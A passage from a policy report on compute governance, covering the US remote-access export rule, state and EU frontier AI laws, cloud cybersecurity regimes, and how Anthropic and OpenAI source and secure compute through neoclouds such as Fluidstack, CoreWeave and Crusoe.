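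The neocloud in the second arrangement provides computing power indirectly to a Chinese company, but it needs a license only if it has the required knowledge. If a broker refuses to name its client, the neocloud now takes a legal risk by selling anyway, because ignoring the refusal could look like willful avoidance. The neocloud therefore has a reason to demand the name or refuse the sale. This incentive could do more to make brokers reveal their clients than a direct duty on brokers, which BIS would struggle to enforce abroad.

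Subletting can leave every company involved with incomplete information. Suppose three European start-ups rent chips from the same neocloud in Spain, and each quietly sublets 300 H100s to a different Chinese company. If BIS adds together the chips used by all the Chinese companies in a data center, the total exceeds the threshold. Each start-up knows about its own Chinese subtenant but not the other two. The neocloud knows how many chips it has rented out but doesn't know that any Chinese company is using them.

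A flow-down clause could fix this by requiring each start-up to get the neocloud's approval before subletting and to name the subtenant's ultimate parent. The neocloud could then add up the chips. The neocloud would still depend on the start-ups to tell the truth, though unusual logins or payments might reveal a hidden subtenant.

The rule is less explicit about data-center landlords. Read literally, BIS's reference to the "owner" of a data center could include the owner of the building. But a landlord that only supplies power and space doesn't transfer any chips, so the duty more naturally falls on the company that owns or runs the machines.

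### Early effects and enforcement

Within weeks, the rule was affecting companies that had not broken it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that suppliers and capital markets were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to a news summary of its findings (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). According to the same summary, Nvidia has reportedly had its partners stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks have paused lending tied to that business.

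These reactions suggest that BIS doesn't have to inspect every neocloud for the rule to have an effect. A small foreign seller may not fear an American regulator, but it usually needs Nvidia's chips and a lender's money. The same caution can hurt honest sellers, as when a Thai neocloud with no Chinese customers loses its loan because the bank doesn't want to investigate who its customers are.

Finding deliberate evasion will be harder. CNAS researchers pointed out in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An inspector can count the servers in a hall but can't see who is logged in to them. Even the Megaspeed investigation lasted about two years before Commerce blacklisted the company.

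BIS hopes other governments will help enforce the rule. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or Entity List designations. This gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to check its data centers, though its government may resent having to enforce another country's rule.

Chinese labs may also adapt within the law. SemiAnalysis expects they could move training to China and run finished models overseas. BIS wants to control large-scale inference as well as training, but inference is easier to divide. Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so a lab could serve customers from 20 unconnected sites with 700 H100s each. If the sites were truly independent, the lab could have 14,000 chips abroad without exceeding the threshold at any site.

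The rule's customer checks at data centers abroad can't restrict the use of chips that are already in China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about 690 H100s per megawatt, that would equal roughly a million H100s, far more than in any of the known rentals. The license requirement for the five added countries may slow further smuggling through them.

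### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a broader approach, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would extend export controls to remote access. BIS would no longer have to base a restriction on the shipment or transfer of a chip, so in principle it could restrict a Chinese company's access to chips in Texas. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis than an interim rule that departs from the agency's earlier opinions. BIS would still have to decide which rentals to restrict.

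The House has passed RASA. In November 2026, Patel and colleagues expected it or a similar bill to advance, partly because Jensen Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip restrictions, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang was back in the job by early December. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would harm American interests, and they doubt politicians have thought through the consequences.

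Stricter chip controls could also become law through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of December 3, 2026, lawmakers were still waiting for President Trump's approval to move forward on them, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

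## Laws that bind developers or only the largest clouds

The remote access rule gives a compute seller duties when it rents many chips to a Chinese company. Most other laws on advanced AI apply to the company that develops a model, not the company that rents it the chips. A few laws regulate cloud companies, but usually only those that are above a certain size or that a regulator has named, and mainly to prevent outages and break-ins.

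### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

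These developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

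New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

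The table compares the three laws with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Training threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Start date | Duty on the compute supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 15 days | January 1, 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | None |
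| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | 72 hours | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025; fines possible a year later | None |

A neocloud would count as a frontier developer under the state laws only if it trained its own model above the threshold. California considered duties for operators of large clusters in SB 1047, but SB 53 addresses cloud computing only through a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute.

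### What developers must disclose about their suppliers

The state laws also require developers to disclose very little about where they get their chips. In California, the report on a new model must include its release date, languages and intended uses, but need not state how much computing went into it or which company supplied the machines.

The requirement that comes closest to covering neoclouds is a security one, under which a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties". A lab that trains on a neocloud's machines can hardly do this well without considering the neocloud's staff and systems. But the lab decides how to describe them, and it may redact details from the published version to protect its own security.

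A lab would often not have to report a theft of its weights from a neocloud, because all three states count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If it did, the lab would have to tell the state, but these laws would not require the neocloud to tell the lab about the break-in. The lab would need to require that in the rental contract.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must contain the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The text doesn't list compute suppliers, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the law. Pozza, Scott and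 White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office, a new part of the Department of Financial Services, can write rules. It might therefore be able to ask for a list of suppliers without a new law.

Another clause of the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. A lab could use it to blame a neocloud whose careless security let a thief in. The clause gives both companies a reason to agree in advance on who is responsible for what, though it doesn't create a duty for the neocloud.

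Illinois's auditors may learn the most about developers' suppliers. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the signed act, gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. It also has them assess the developer's internal controls, in a passage that mentions the developer's contractors. An auditor could presumably read the developer's contract with a neocloud and ask to see the neocloud's security certificates, but the text gives the auditor no right to inspect the neocloud itself. Large developers must start these audits in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

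### The EU AI Act

In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, not a cloud company. Every such developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer could know this before training starts, since it has to reserve the chips in advance.

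Unlike the state laws, the Act requires developers to document how much computing they used and how long training took, and to show this to the Commission on request. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the amount of computing from the chips used and their running time, much as a seller could estimate it from its invoices. But the Act doesn't require a neocloud to check the figure, and it isn't clear that the developer has to name the neocloud.

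The duty to protect the model extends to its "physical infrastructure". If a lab's weights sit on a neocloud's machines in a landlord's building, the lab remains responsible for making sure that both are secure enough. It can do this only through its contracts and careful choice of suppliers. A lab that takes the duty seriously could therefore improve a neocloud's security more than a regulator that never contacts the neocloud.

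### The case for following the lab

These laws apply to a lab whether it rents from Amazon, from Fluidstack or through three brokers, which is the main reason to think that small sellers matter less for overseeing known labs. If OpenAI moved a training run from Microsoft to a neocloud with poor customer checks, its duties under California law would stay the same. Labs are also unlikely to escape these laws by moving to another state. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states.

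A law that binds the developer also avoids the need to add up compute across sellers, because the developer knows how much it used in total. It also knows which chips trained the model and which ran a chatbot.

The law is weak because the government depends on the developer's own account of how much compute it used. Suppose a lab reported that a model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the true figure was 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The state would need outside evidence to show that the law applied, and the compute sellers' invoices would be some of the best. An attorney general could probably demand them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the lab and some idea of which companies had supplied it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets them.

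The revenue limit leaves another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, rent a large cluster from a neocloud and train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations while earning almost nothing. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which puts them below the compute threshold. Europe's lower threshold should cover more of them.

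Developer laws do much less for export controls. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia could have done about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, too few for the American laws to apply. The EU AI Act might apply to a model trained with that much compute, but only if INF Tech offered it in Europe, and even then the Act wouldn't restrict which chips the company could rent. A state also can't supervise a lab it doesn't know about. A developer that trained a dangerous model in secret would be breaking the law in California, but the company renting out the chips might be the only outsider able to notice.

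### Europe's cybersecurity directive

The EU's NIS2 directive regulates the compute sellers themselves. It sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important industries, and EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law. It covers data-center services as well as cloud services, so it applies to data-center landlords, which most American proposals leave out.

The directive generally exempts small companies. A cloud company must comply if it has at least 50 employees, or if its annual revenue and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Neoclouds can have very few employees, but chips are so expensive that they reach the financial limits quickly. At $2.20 per GPU-hour, a typical new cluster of 2,048 H100s would earn

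2,048 × 8,760 hours × $2.20 ≈ $39 million a year

if customers rented all of it. Its chips alone would probably put the balance sheet over the limit. Most neoclouds with a full cluster in Europe should therefore be large enough, and Amsterdam-based Nebius certainly is. An individual who lists one machine on a marketplace is not.

The definition of a cloud service leaves more doubt about who is covered than the size test does. It requires a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" that customers can manage on demand. This fits a neocloud that rents machines by the hour, but fits poorly when one rents a whole cluster to a single lab for five years. Such a neocloud might still be covered because of its other customers, or because it runs a data center. A broker that only introduces buyers to sellers probably provides neither a cloud service nor a data center service.

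Companies under NIS2 must manage their security risks, including those from their suppliers. They must warn the national authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report within a month of that notice. If a thief copied a lab's weights from a neocloud in Europe, the neocloud itself would usually have to report the break-in, even if nobody was hurt. NIS2 therefore fills part of the gap that the state laws leave in protecting weights.

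The NIS2 directive does almost nothing to identify end users. It requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, but not companies that rent out chips. A neocloud could comply fully with NIS2 and still not know who was behind a shell company renting 10,000 chips.

### Critical suppliers in European finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial companies running when their technology fails. It lets the EU's three financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. They named the first 19 in November 2025. Huertas and Schmidt's *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reproduces the list, which includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM but no neocloud.

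The list does include two data-center landlords, Equinix and InterXion (the European business of Digital Realty). A landlord can therefore face closer supervision than a neocloud tenant that runs tens of thousands of chips in its building.

The selection method explains this result. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the supervisors began with registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, which critical functions it supported and how easily its customers could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the final decision.

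This test measures how many financial companies would suffer if a supplier failed. A neocloud that rents 100,000 chips to one AI lab might have no banks among its customers, so it would score very low. It matters to AI oversight because it puts so many chips in the hands of one developer, which the test doesn't measure. Later rounds could add a neocloud if banks came to depend on one, but its supervisors would still focus on keeping the banks running.

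Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, recommend changes and impose penalty payments if it doesn't cooperate. In serious cases, national authorities can make financial companies stop using it. None of these powers is meant for identifying a cloud company's other customers.

DORA can affect a neocloud even if regulators have not designated it. A bank that uses a neocloud for an important function needs a contract that gives the bank and its regulators audit rights and requires notice of incidents. The bank also has to know about significant subcontractors, so if a hyperscaler served it with chips rented from a neocloud, the bank would need to find out about the neocloud.

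The banks' registers give European regulators a record of the chain from the customer back to its suppliers. Oversight of AI through the cloud usually starts at the other end, with a seller that has to identify the end user. Starting with the customer avoids some of that difficulty because a customer normally knows whom it pays, even when the companies further back don't know the customer. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require labs to keep a similar register.

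### Singapore's digital infrastructure rules

Singapore also uses designation. In 2024, its parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act to cover "foundational digital infrastructure", meaning cloud computing and data-center services. The amendment lets the cybersecurity commissioner designate major providers whose failure could disrupt many businesses or organizations in Singapore. Designated companies must follow security standards and report certain incidents.

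The government also announced a separate Digital Infrastructure Act to deal with outages not caused by cyberattacks. In October 2023, for example, a cooling failure at an Equinix data center had interrupted services at two large banks, DBS and Citibank.

The 2024 amendment does not exclude neoclouds, but few seem likely to meet its test. If all of Megaspeed's machines had failed, for example, Alibaba would have suffered, but most Singaporean businesses would hardly have noticed. Even if the commissioner had designated Megaspeed, it would have had to report security incidents but not the names of its customers.

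### The EU's cloud and AI proposal

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign companies. The act aims to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that European companies' share of the local cloud market has fallen from about 29 percent in 2017.

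The proposal would give public bodies criteria, with four levels of assurance, for judging whether a cloud service is safe enough from foreign control. A ministry choosing between CoreWeave and Nebius might have to consider whether a foreign government could interfere with either one. The ministry would be checking who controls the seller, not the customer as in a KYC check. A neocloud that rents only to AI labs would have little reason to seek an assurance level, since the criteria are for public buyers.

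If the Act succeeds, it could still change which sellers matter, because more of Europe's chips may belong to local neoclouds, over which the United States has less power than over Amazon. But Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the rules to preserve the status quo more than they open the market to new suppliers. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still working on the proposal in mid-November and that several companies and groups, most of them foreign, considered it discriminatory.

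### A model bill with no minimum size

Laws on cloud companies don't have to exempt small ones. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, includes a draft federal bill that would cover any company offering IaaS or a managed platform, and any company that owns or controls such a provider. The bill excludes companies that use their data centers only for themselves.

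Ramzanali thought a size threshold was unnecessary because small businesses had no meaningful part in the cloud market. This is reasonably accurate for general cloud computing, where he put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds, but not for GPU rental, where SemiAnalysis counted 209 companies two months later.

The bill is mainly about competition. A covered company couldn't own a business that develops or sells AI models, and would have to treat similar customers alike. It couldn't offer volume discounts or charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. These rules would apply to a neocloud with one cluster as well as to Amazon. SpaceX would have to give up either its AI lab or its compute rental business.

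Separating clouds from AI developers would address Heim and colleagues' concern about cloud companies with a stake in a lab. It wouldn't help with a neocloud that gets most of its revenue from one lab, because the neocloud can fear losing that revenue without owning a stake in the lab.

The duty to treat similar customers alike could make some oversight harder. A neocloud that turned away a suspicious new company might have to show that the company differed from the customers it accepted. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing service, which could help a dishonest customer prepare its answers.

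For KYC, the bill would order BIS to finish the 2024 IaaS proposal within 90 days, without the reports on large AI training runs. Ramzanali cites complaints that those reports were unworkable and didn't address proven risks. The identity checks would therefore apply only to US sellers of IaaS and their foreign customers, not to every company the bill covers.

The difference matters for several kinds of seller. If Nebius sold to Americans from the Netherlands, it could have competition duties, but it would have no KYC duty unless it sold through an American company. A company that offers only a managed platform would have the competition duties but might not have the KYC duty, depending on how much control its customers have over their software. A US neocloud whose only customer was an American lab would have to establish that the lab was American, but wouldn't have to report anything about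 the models the lab trained.

If enacted, the bill would still strengthen the 2024 proposal by giving its explicit duties for foreign resellers a new basis in statute. President Trump revoked the order on which those duties rested.

### Coverage by kind of seller

The table shows which companies have duties under each law as sellers or hosts of computing. It leaves out duties that a company such as Google has as an AI developer. "Partly" means that the law covers only some companies of that kind, or only some of their business. The table also includes, for comparison, the American measures aimed directly at compute sellers.

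| Law or proposal | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Reseller or broker | GPU marketplace | Landlord | Must the seller identify customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| NIS2 | Covered | Partly: most with a full cluster | Partly | Partly | Partly: exempts small ones | No |
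| DORA, direct supervision | Covered | Not covered: none on the first list | Partly: some listed IT companies also resell cloud services | Not covered | Partly: two on the first list | No |
| Singapore's 2024 amendment | Partly: if designated | Partly: if designated | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Partly: if designated | No |
| EU cloud proposal, public buying rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Probably not covered | No |
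| Vanderbilt bill, competition duties | Covered | Covered | Partly: if it offers the service itself | Partly: if it offers the service itself | Not covered | No |
| 2024 IaaS proposal and Vanderbilt KYC duty | Covered | Partly: US companies | Partly: foreign ones through their US supplier | Partly | Not covered | Yes, foreign customers |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Partly: very large clusters | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, large users |
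| Remote access rule | Partly: sites abroad | Partly: sites abroad | Partly | Partly | Probably not covered | In practice, for large rentals abroad |

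## Labs that build through specialist providers

Under the laws in force in late 2026, an American lab could fill an entire American data center with its own work, and none of the companies behind the site would have to tell the government what the lab was training there. Anthropic is moving toward this arrangement and owns very little of the infrastructure it uses. By June 30, 2026, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment since January. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) took both figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its planned IPO.

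Amazon, Google and Microsoft are still Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They also develop their own AI, and Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing chips itself and placing them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct.

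### Fluidstack's sites for Anthropic

In November 2025, Fluidstack (2025) announced a $50 billion deal to build data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas, with more sites to follow. The companies expected sites to open throughout 2026. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its first dedicated facility began operating that year, and a US subsidiary of Fluidstack provides development and operations services.

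Fluidstack, which began as a marketplace for spare computing power, is small for a project of this size. In July 2026 it raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). That valuation is less than a sixth of the value of its deal with Anthropic, so other companies have to supply most of the money and property.

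For example, Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is building the River Bend campus in Louisiana, starting with 245 megawatts for computing equipment. Hut 8's agreement with Anthropic and Fluidstack could eventually cover 2,295 megawatts at this and other sites. Fluidstack is the tenant and will operate the computers. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* notes that Google has guaranteed all of Fluidstack's lease payments.

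The chips may belong to yet another company. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company created for the purpose would buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic at sites in four states. In *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, Dina (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic took a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centers, with Google's backing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, is also financing Anthropic's chip rent through notes worth up to $42 billion.

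If River Bend follows this plan, Hut 8 will own the building, investors will own the chips, Fluidstack will run them and Anthropic will be the only user. The investors could take the chips back if Anthropic stopped paying, but they would have no passwords and no reason to know what the chips were doing.

At the rate of about 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply, the first 245 megawatts would supply roughly

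245 × 916 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents.

At 40 percent utilization, that is enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 13 days. The real figure depends on which TPUs Anthropic installs.

### Akamai's contract with Anthropic

On September 24, 2026, Akamai, a company best known for delivering websites quickly and protecting them from attack, announced a seven-year contract under which Anthropic will buy about $11.6 billion of cloud services. The total could grow by $9 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. Akamai has to spend about $5.5 billion of its own money on the capacity (Nordqvist, 2026, *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*), so it will presumably own the machines as well as run them.

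The contract is for CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary servers. The ClusterMAX testers had marked Akamai down for lacking the latest GPUs, but Anthropic doesn't need them for this work. AI labs use CPUs for jobs such as preparing data and running the code that AI agents write. These jobs add almost nothing to a training run's total operations, and Akamai may never hold a copy of Claude's weights. The contract's dollar value is therefore a poor guide to its importance for oversight.

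Anthropic also received a warrant, a right to acquire shares, that could give it up to 5 percent of Akamai, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*. It can claim more of the shares as it buys more services. The lab may therefore own part of the cloud company, the reverse of the arrangement that worried Heim and colleagues. A 5 percent stake wouldn't give Anthropic control, but the $11.6 billion deal already gives Akamai a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

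### OpenAI with CoreWeave and Crusoe

OpenAI's arrangement with CoreWeave is closer to ordinary cloud rental. CoreWeave generally owns and runs the chips, often in buildings it rents. It announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, and by September it put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion.

Crusoe developed its campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project. The campus has eight buildings and about 1.2 gigawatts of power. Oracle leases the site and runs the computers for OpenAI, which was using the first of them by September 2025. The Financial Times reported that Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the site for around $40 billion. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand there.

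Crusoe also sells cloud services on its own chips, which makes it a neocloud, but in Abilene it is closer to a landlord. A law that assigned duties by type of company could therefore require Crusoe to provide records that only Oracle has.

| Arrangement | Size and dates | Who owns the machines | Who runs them | Who could switch them off, besides the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack for Anthropic at River Bend | 245 MW at first; agreed December 2025, first hall due in 2027 | Reportedly a company that investors finance | Fluidstack | Fluidstack, or Hut 8 through the power supply |
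| Akamai for Anthropic | $11.6 billion over seven years from 2026 | Akamai, presumably | Akamai | Akamai |
| CoreWeave for OpenAI | Up to $22.4 billion in contracts signed in 2025 | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave, or its landlord through the power supply |
| Crusoe for OpenAI in Abilene | About 1.2 GW; in use since 2025 | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle, or Crusoe through the power supply |

### Suppliers that may change

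A list like this goes out of date quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total commitments came to about $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus. About $213.8 billion of that could be cancelled or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding funding or a building.

Anthropic's deal with Lambda is similarly uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that it was worth $35 billion, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026). Hut 8 is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas, and Nvidia reportedly holds the lease. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure its own lease there. Another neocloud, Nscale, is to supply about 460 megawatts in West Virginia for a reported $45 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, but has promised only its "best efforts" to raise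 the money.

Anthropic's largest short-term supplier appears to be SpaceX, which owns the Nvidia chips it rents out and has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's suppliers could therefore change by summer, even if a regulator had approved them in December.

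### What the supplier can still contribute

When a lab takes a whole site, its supplier knows who the customer is. Hut 8, for example, named Anthropic in a press release. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would add almost nothing, except perhaps confirmation that the lab hadn't sublet part of the site. It is more useful to ask whether the supplier can see training runs, must report them and could refuse to host them.

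A cloud operator such as CoreWeave can see the most. Its Mission Control software monitors its machines, so it can tell which are busy and when they fail. In 2025 it also bought Weights & Biases, whose software many AI developers use to track a model's progress during training. But a lab can keep its training records on its own machines, and CoreWeave's customers would be unlikely to stay if it read their records without permission.

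Labs also use their own software to decide where work runs. Anthropic spent years building what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns jobs to four families of chips at different suppliers. Anthropic therefore probably holds the record most useful to a regulator, the list of jobs with their sizes and start times. A supplier would see its chips become busy without knowing whether they were training a new model or serving customers.

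An operator of a dedicated site, such as Fluidstack, can see much the same things if it manages the machines and the network. Unlike an ordinary neocloud, it doesn't have to separate the lab's activity from that of other customers.

The landlord shares this advantage. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building in which one job used most of the power, and River Bend might look like that during a large training run. With a fast enough power meter, Hut 8 might be able to tell that Anthropic was doing such a run, even without access to the computers. It couldn't tell what the model was for, and inference or reinforcement learning spread over the same site could hide the run's power pattern.

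No supplier in these American arrangements has a legal duty to report a training run. The remote access rule concerns Chinese companies, and the state AI laws apply to the lab. A supplier might not be free to report one voluntarily either, since cloud contracts usually oblige it to keep a customer's business confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

An operator can easily refuse a run by disconnecting the machines, but doing so is much harder commercially. If Fluidstack stopped serving Anthropic at River Bend without a legal order, it would probably breach its contract and lose the income that pays its rent. Google's guarantee would protect Hut 8 if Fluidstack couldn't pay, but it wouldn't save Fluidstack's business. SpaceX can end its contract more easily, by giving 90 days' notice, but 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time.

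A landlord can cut the power to a dedicated site without affecting other tenants, but this could shut down a service that millions of people use if the lab ran its public models in the same building. Some of Anthropic's planned facilities will also generate electricity on site from natural gas, according to Global Data Center Hub. An order to the local utility wouldn't be enough to stop these facilities.

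### When the lab becomes the operator

The supplier's role can shrink further. In June 2026, Particle News' *Anthropic signs 12 preliminary US datacenter leases totaling over 1 GW* described plans for Anthropic to run its own servers in leased buildings and avoid the markup that cloud companies charge. If it does, a reporting duty for IaaS providers would apply to no one at those sites, because the landlord would sell only space and electricity and Anthropic would supply its own computing power.

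Theseus Infrastructure shows how hard it can be to classify an arrangement from the outside. In August 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced that Theseus, a new company, would "develop, operate and lease" data centers for Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, will own it. Dina points out that the partners announced no sites or sizes. "Operate" could mean running the chips, or only the cooling and power. California's SB 1047 would have put its duties on whoever operated a computing cluster, so whether Theseus had any duties under the bill could have depended on which meaning applied.

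Suppliers will be able to see less and less of what labs that follow this path are doing. Oversight through the cloud relies on a separate company running the machines, and the largest customers may be the most able to do without one.

### Whose job it is to protect the weights

The risk of theft doesn't depend on who holds the lease. Leasing a whole site does prevent one problem that the ClusterMAX testers found repeatedly, where one customer could get into another's machines. But it also puts a lot of valuable equipment in one known place, which contractors from several companies may need to enter.

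Labs' safety frameworks, the policies they publish for handling dangerous capabilities, describe how they will protect model weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses the use of other companies' machines most directly. Its 2025 versions set a security standard called ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to a model in May of that year. The standard aimed to stop most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state attacks. Anthropic also promised to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ from its own. That promise covers a site such as River Bend, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the documentation or letting an outsider inspect the site.

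Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He reasoned that weights can't be safer than the machines that hold them, so a promise to withstand corporate spies has to cover spies at Anthropic's own cloud suppliers. His conclusion depends partly on whether a supplier's employees count as outside attackers or as insiders, because the policy excluded the most sophisticated insiders. His basic point applies equally to Fluidstack and Amazon. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

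The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for the company's more dangerous models, including supply chain protection and regular independent audits. It doesn't set specific terms for machines that CoreWeave or Oracle owns.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels developed by the research organization RAND, with stricter levels for more dangerous capabilities. Google mostly trains models in its own data centers, so outside suppliers matter less to it, though they may matter more now that it also rents capacity from SpaceX.

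Suppliers publish much less about what they do for a particular lab. They mainly point to general credentials such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Fluidstack must have had at least one of these to earn its Gold rating in the 2025 ClusterMAX tests, and CoreWeave and Akamai both advertise several.

An audit of the lab doesn't necessarily cover its suppliers' security. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor can either include a supplier's controls or leave them out and assume that the supplier has them in place. Companies usually leave out their cloud suppliers, because including them requires the supplier's cooperation. The lab's auditor might confirm that employees use strong passwords, then rely on someone else's report for the locks, guards and firmware. If the supplier has no report covering that building, or the report is a year old, nobody independent may have checked the current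 controls there.

Outside testers can't easily make up for this. The ClusterMAX team examines a provider by getting an account, which isn't possible at a site with only one tenant.

The lab is then the most likely inspector. It has a strong reason to check security, since stolen weights could cost it billions of dollars. But it wouldn't bear all the harm from a theft, because other people could suffer if a criminal group or a hostile government used the model. The lab is also short of computing power and in a hurry, which may make it reluctant to reject a site over poor security. Even Illinois's auditors will have no right of their own to enter the building.

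### Regulating the lab instead

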